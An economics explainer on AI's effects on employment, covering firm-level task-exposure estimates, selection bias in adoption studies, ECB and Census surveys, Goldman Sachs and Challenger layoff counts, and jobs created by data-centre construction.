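A customer service job and a sales manager's job might each consist of four tasks that take equal time. A basic chatbot can do a quarter of every customer service task, while expense software can do all of one of the sales manager's tasks and none of the other three. Average exposure is 25% in both jobs. The sales manager can spend the time saved on the three tasks the software can't do, which may make sales managers worth more to the firm. The customer service agent has no task that is free of AI, so the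 firm is more likely to need fewer agents.

The estimates fit this account. An occupation whose average exposure was one standard deviation higher lost about 14.5% of its share of the firm's employment over five years. If the exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5%. For example, an occupation with 10% of a firm's staff would drop to about 8.5% with higher average exposure alone, or to about 9.3% if its exposure was also more concentrated. To keep everyone in the occupation employed, the firm would have to grow its total staff by about 17% in the first case and 7.5% in the second.

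Firms that adopted more AI grew faster in revenue, profits and employment, and they employed many of the people in exposed occupations. Within firms, employment in well-paid and highly exposed occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to those in the lowest-paid and least exposed occupations. When Hampole and colleagues took the faster growth of adopters into account, they found that the well-paid occupations had slightly increased their share of all jobs.

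In the business, finance and engineering occupations that AI hurt most, employment shares still fell by almost 2% over five years. Food preparation's share of employment also fell, although AI can do very little of that work, because restaurants adopted less AI and grew more slowly than the companies that used it heavily. Overall, exposure to AI accounts for about 14% of the variation in how occupations' employment shares changed.

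The data end in 2023, so they mostly describe older AI, such as fraud detection models. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to apply to generative AI, but the balance between them could be worse for workers. A system that can read, write, calculate and use software will affect most tasks in an office job, which raises average exposure and spreads it more evenly across tasks. In their model, both changes reduce demand for the occupation, so it would take more growth to save the same number of jobs.

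### Growing firms may adopt AI first

Comparing firms that use AI with those that don't can mislead even if the adoption data are perfect, because firms choose whether to adopt. In a hypothetical example where AI has no effect on hiring, 50 of 100 firms with full order books are hiring and 40 use AI. Of 100 firms with thin order books, 10 are hiring and 10 use AI. Within each group, AI users are as likely to be hiring as other firms. Across both groups, however, 42% of AI users are hiring, compared with 26% of other firms, because AI users are more likely to have full order books.

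| | Firms that use AI | Firms that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Full order books | 40 firms, 20 hiring | 60 firms, 30 hiring |
| Thin order books | 10 firms, 1 hiring | 90 firms, 9 hiring |
| All firms | 50 firms, 21 hiring (42%) | 150 firms, 39 hiring (26%) |

A researcher who couldn't see firms' order books would find AI users 16 percentage points more likely to hire. Economists call this selection, and real adopters do differ from other firms. Hampole and colleagues found that firms with AI use one standard deviation higher had about 31% higher sales, 42% higher profits and 11% higher average pay. They also note that earlier research by Acemoglu and colleagues attributed most of the link between AI adoption and firm growth to selection.

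To get around the problem, Hampole and colleagues looked for a reason to adopt AI that is unrelated to a firm's prospects, and settled on the universities where each firm had traditionally recruited. If one bank has always hired from Boston University and another from Wharton, and Boston University begins to produce more AI graduates, AI becomes cheaper for the first bank to adopt. The first bank's growth relative to the second then reflects AI, provided the recruiting link doesn't help it in some other way.

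That condition is hard to guarantee. A university that turns out more AI specialists may also turn out better programmers in general, or sit in a booming city. However, the first version of the paper by Hampole and colleagues, from February 2025, used a different source of variation, based on the other companies from which a firm tends to recruit. The three employment results barely changed, although the estimated fall in demand for related skills was more than twice as large in the first version:

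| Result | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average exposure: change in an occupation's share of staff | −14% | −14.5% |
| More uneven exposure across tasks: change in its share of staff | +8% | +7.5% |
| Most exposed against least exposed occupations, inside firms | −3.5% | −3.1% |
| Higher task exposure: change in demand for related skills | −4.5% | −2% |

Correcting for which firms chose to adopt AI raised its estimated effect on firm growth by about 30%. Hampole and colleagues think this is because the early adopters were mostly large, profitable companies, which tend to grow more slowly than small ones. This kind of selection can make AI's effect look smaller or larger than it is, depending on which firms adopt first.

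### European firms that use AI

*Artificial Intelligence*, an ECB blog post from March (Lebastard and Sondermann, 2026), gives details of the European survey results that Lane described that month. It compares firms of similar size and age in the same country and sector, with similar recent changes in sales, profits, investment and outlook. Firms that used AI were no more or less likely to be adding staff than firms that didn't. Firms that used it intensively were about 4% more likely to be adding staff, and firms that invested in it were nearly 2% more likely.

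The 4% seems to mean 4 percentage points, for example 24% of firms hiring instead of 20%. About 7% of the roughly 5,000 firms in the survey reported significant use of AI. That is some 350 firms, so 4 percentage points is about 14 of them. The effect comes from small firms, while AI made no difference to employment at large ones. The regression also measures only whether a firm's workforce grew, so a workshop that takes on one person counts as much as a bank that takes on 500. The result may still be right, but it is weak evidence that AI is adding many jobs in Europe.

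The controls address some of the selection problem, since a firm's sales and outlook are a fair guide to its order book. But they may also hide part of AI's effect, because if AI raises a firm's sales and the firm hires to meet the extra demand, comparing firms with the same sales growth leaves out that hiring.

Only 15% of the firms that used AI gave lower labour costs as a reason. Those firms hired less and laid off more than others, while firms that used AI for research, development and innovation hired more. The average is positive largely because so few European firms had adopted AI to save on staff, and it could turn negative if more of them did. Lebastard and Sondermann found no sign of this in firms' plans for the following year. But more than a quarter of German firms expect AI to lead to job cuts over five years, according to an Ifo Institute survey cited in RTÉ's *AI may be creating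 instead of destroying jobs for now*.

A second European study reached a similar conclusion. Moder and Pommer cite Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) for initial evidence that firms in the European Union become more productive when they adopt AI, without replacing labour in the short term. This appears to be the European Investment Bank study of more than 12,000 firms that the website NeuronFeed describes. That study found that AI raised output per worker by 4% without harming employment. The gain came from "capital deepening", meaning that each worker had more equipment and software. A firm that keeps the same number of workers and raises output per worker by 4% produces 4% more. European adopters seem to have found buyers for that extra output so far.

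Humlum and Vestergaard found in Danish records that the decline among young workers was no steeper at firms that encouraged the use of AI. If AI were holding these workers back, one would expect a steeper decline at those firms. The Danish result fits poorly with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that junior employment in the United States fell at firms that adopted AI.

Perhaps something other than AI is holding back young Danes. Employer encouragement may also be a poor measure of how much workers use AI. According to Hampole and colleagues' summary, earlier work by Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers, especially younger and higher-achieving ones, had widely adopted generative AI by 2024. Many people use chatbots without waiting for their employer's approval. Hosseini and Lichtinger identified adopters by whether they had advertised for someone to build AI into the business, which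 is a much stronger commitment than encouraging workers to use it. The Danish result still counts against the idea that AI reduces junior hiring wherever managers welcome it.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Employers' own explanations for layoffs may offer a simpler way to gauge AI's effect on jobs than statistical analysis. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs of the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers normally lay off or dismiss between 1.5 and 2 million people every month, so companies have blamed AI for roughly 0.3% of the total.

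| Measure | Jobs per month |
|---|---|
| Layoffs attributed to AI, average for May 2023 to October 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | 5,000 |
| Announced cuts attributed to AI, May 2026 (Challenger) | 38,579 |
| Announced cuts attributed to AI, October 2026 (Challenger) | 1,265 |
| Announced cuts for all reasons, May 2026 (implied by Challenger's figures) | About 96,000 |
| Net drag of AI on employment, as of June 2026 (Goldman Sachs model) | 11,000 |
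| All layoffs and dismissals in a normal month | 1.5 to 2 million |

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, keeps its own monthly count of announced job cuts. In May 2026, employers cited AI for a record 38,579 of them, about 40% of that month's total. By October the number had fallen by 97%, to the lowest of the year. The count can swing without any change in what AI can do, because a handful of large companies can dominate a single month and the reasons companies give can go in and out of fashion. If Goldman's count for May was close to Challenger's, as it was for October, almost a fifth of the 208,000 came from May.

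A company may have good reasons to blame AI for cuts that have little to do with it. Investors would probably rather hear that a firm has become more efficient than that it hired too many people in 2021 or has weak sales. Spending on AI can also lead to job cuts. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm said in April that AI was replacing "the money for those roles", whether or not it was replacing the roles themselves. A software company that dismisses 1,000 people to help pay for computing power can truthfully name AI as the reason, even if AI has taken over none of their work.

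The count also understates AI's effect by at least as much as it overstates it. Lichtenberg points out that it leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that managers never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. In both payroll and household data, most of AI's effect on workers appears to have come through weaker hiring, which a count of layoffs cannot pick up. The count also leaves out job cuts at firms that lose business to AI. A translation agency whose customers have switched to a chatbot will probably report a lack of orders. "Market and economic conditions" have now overtaken AI as the main reason companies give for cuts in 2026, at 130,531 so far, and some of those conditions may involve AI. Some companies may also prefer not to mention AI because data centres are now unpopular with many voters.

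Goldman's economists separately modeled AI's net effect and estimated a drag of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. That is more than twice the average monthly count of announced layoffs, which is consistent with missing hires mattering more than dismissals. Over a year, the drag would total 132,000 jobs, or less than 0.1% of American employment.

Goldman forecasts more job displacement than it has measured so far. In its outlook for 2027, quoted by Cameron (2026) in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, its economists say that an "AI-driven layoff wave" has yet to arrive. They expect a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market to last through 2027 and displacement to grow in later years. In August they had described AI's effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI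 Taking Human Jobs*. By late October, the bank was reporting weaker hiring beyond the technology industry.

### Jobs building data centres

AI also creates work before anyone uses it, because people have to build the data centres, wire them and make the equipment. Moder and Pommer did not explicitly count these jobs. Dong and Briggs estimate that the parts of construction most involved in data centres have 319,000 more jobs than they would have if their employment had followed the broader construction trend since 2022.

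Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from the 319,000 construction jobs doesn't give AI's net effect on employment, because the two figures measure different things. The layoffs figure is a total of dismissals over three and a half years, and many of those people will have found other work by now. The construction figure is an estimate of how many extra jobs exist at one moment. Neither figure includes people whom firms never hired.

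Goldman's estimate also depends on what construction would have looked like without data centres. If an electrician leaves a housebuilder to work on a data centre, the data-centre group gains one job and the rest of construction loses one. The gap between them widens, but the total number of working electricians stays the same. A slump in housebuilding would also widen the gap. The net number of jobs created could therefore be well below 319,000. But the figure covers only construction, and factories that make servers, cables and steel frames have been hiring too.

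Goldman's estimate rose from 212,000 at the start of June by 107,000 in six months, or about 18,000 a month. That is faster than the 11,000 jobs a month that Goldman thought AI was eliminating in the affected industries. If both figures are right, AI may have been adding slightly to American employment in the second half of 2026. Both are model estimates, so the exact balance is uncertain, but they make a large negative effect on total employment harder to believe.

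The November jobs report has the same pattern. Total employment fell by 6,000, but specialist contractors for non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs, and makers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500. Without these industries, the fall would have been about 21,000. Not all of those jobs are related to AI, but Ariane Curtis of the consultancy Capital Economics called the data-centre build-out the one continuing "bright spot".

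Data-centre building probably contributed little to the ECB's 15-point gap. Electricians count as low-risk, so extra work for them raises low-risk employment. But low-risk jobs grew by about 5 million between 2019 and 2025, and even if all 319,000 construction jobs had been low-risk and had already existed in May 2025, they would account for only about 6% of that growth. The sector fixed effects also remove most of the boom's effect on the gap, because a boom among building contractors raises employment across the whole industry. The investment matters much more for total employment, which the ECB's regression does not measure.

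These jobs may not last, because construction crews move on when a data centre is finished and running it takes far fewer people. Employment stays above trend only while companies keep starting new projects. Goldman expects the boost from AI investment to be close to its peak, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). Losing all 319,000 jobs would reduce American employment by about 0.2%. Displaced illustrators and customer service agents are also unlikely to have retrained as electricians.

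### Industries that use AI most

*There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes two comparisons between industries that the Financial Times reported in autumn 2026. Eric Basmajian, a financial researcher, looked at the three industries that use AI most: information, professional services and finance. Productivity there grew at a trend rate of 2.2% before 2022 and has grown at 5.0% since. Basmajian estimated that about 15% of jobs had been affected so far. Goldman Sachs found a growing link between an industry's exposure to AI and unemployment among its workers, even outside technology, in fields such as finance, telecommunications and administration.

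Faster productivity growth can come from more output or fewer workers. A firm that dismisses five of its 100 staff and still produces the same amount has raised its productivity by 5.3%. Wilkins reports that one of the newspaper's main cautions was that the figures may reflect lower headcount more than a surge in these industries' output.

Three industries are also a very small sample, and much besides AI affected these three after 2022. They had hired heavily during the pandemic, and Iscenko and Curto Millet consider them especially sensitive to interest rates. If firms hired more people in 2021 than they needed, productivity would have looked poor in 2022 and improved when they let people go, with or without AI.

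In Goldman's comparison of a wider set of industries, those outside manufacturing that have adopted more AI have had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. The bank calls the relationship statistically significant. Hampole and colleagues found that firms grew faster when they adopted AI. Both findings can be true, because a growing firm may take business from its competitors.

Evidence that AI adopters hire more, in Europe or America, is weak reassurance about total employment, because adopters may grow at their rivals' expense. For example, an industry might have two banks with 100 employees each. If one adopts AI, cuts its prices and wins customers from the other, it might grow to 110 staff while the other shrinks to 80. Employment growth would be 30 percentage points higher at the adopter than at its rival, even though the industry's total employment fell from 200 to 190. The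 ECB's comparison between occupations has the same missing intercept, since it also measures relative changes and not the change in the total.

The periods also differ, which may matter more. Hampole and colleagues studied AI that specialists built inside large companies before 2024, while Goldman's recent data cover a time when any office could buy a general-purpose model. In the Census Bureau's latest survey, 25.0% of American workplaces use AI, and more than 60% do in computing and publishing. Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. Growth in adoption has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten staff, and Lebastard and Sondermann found the benefits to employment in Europe among small firms of this kind.

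### Whether Europe is different

Two-thirds of European firms in the ECB's survey reported that their staff use AI, compared with 25.0% of American workplaces in the Census Bureau's survey. This gap doesn't show that Europe is ahead, because the ECB counted a firm if its employees used AI at all, whereas the Census Bureau asks whether the business uses it in any of its functions. A firm whose bookkeeper occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy up an email could easily count in the first survey but not the second. Lebastard and Sondermann warn that studies of the two regions are hard to compare because the scale of investment and the timing of adoption differ so much.

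French evidence suggests that the effects on workers are nevertheless similar. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that since the end of 2022, hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can do or assist. Fewer contracts are ending, too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively is no different from that at other firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same pattern in American payroll records. Purely American causes, such as the change in the tax treatment of research costs, are unlikely to explain the pattern in both countries. But higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom affected both, so the French evidence does not rule them out.

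Wilkins notes that the Financial Times treated the link across industries between AI use, rising productivity and falling employment as an American one. The link could reflect the US recovery from the pandemic, or Europe may be at an earlier stage, with few firms using AI intensively and fewer still using it to cut labour costs.

Lane's speeches this autumn support the second reading. At the end of October, Lane told a Federal Reserve conference in San Francisco that spending on AI was a "significant stimulus" to the euro-area economy, according to Europe Data. Digital investment reached an estimated 3.3% of the euro area's output in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports. European firms also earn money by supplying the global AI industry. For now, much of AI's effect on the European economy seems to come from this spending, and less from replacing workers. Lane said adoption was uneven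 and still fairly early, and that the size and timing of any wider transformation were highly uncertain, according to Radiocor's *Bce*.

Lane added that European households are mostly positive about AI's effect on jobs. But two weeks earlier, WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026) reported that Lane expects growing use of AI in European firms to weaken employees' position and hold back their pay. If so, Europe's employment figures could stay healthy for some time while workers lose bargaining power. Azar and colleagues found a similar pattern in the US, where starting pay in exposed office jobs had fallen without a significant change in employment.
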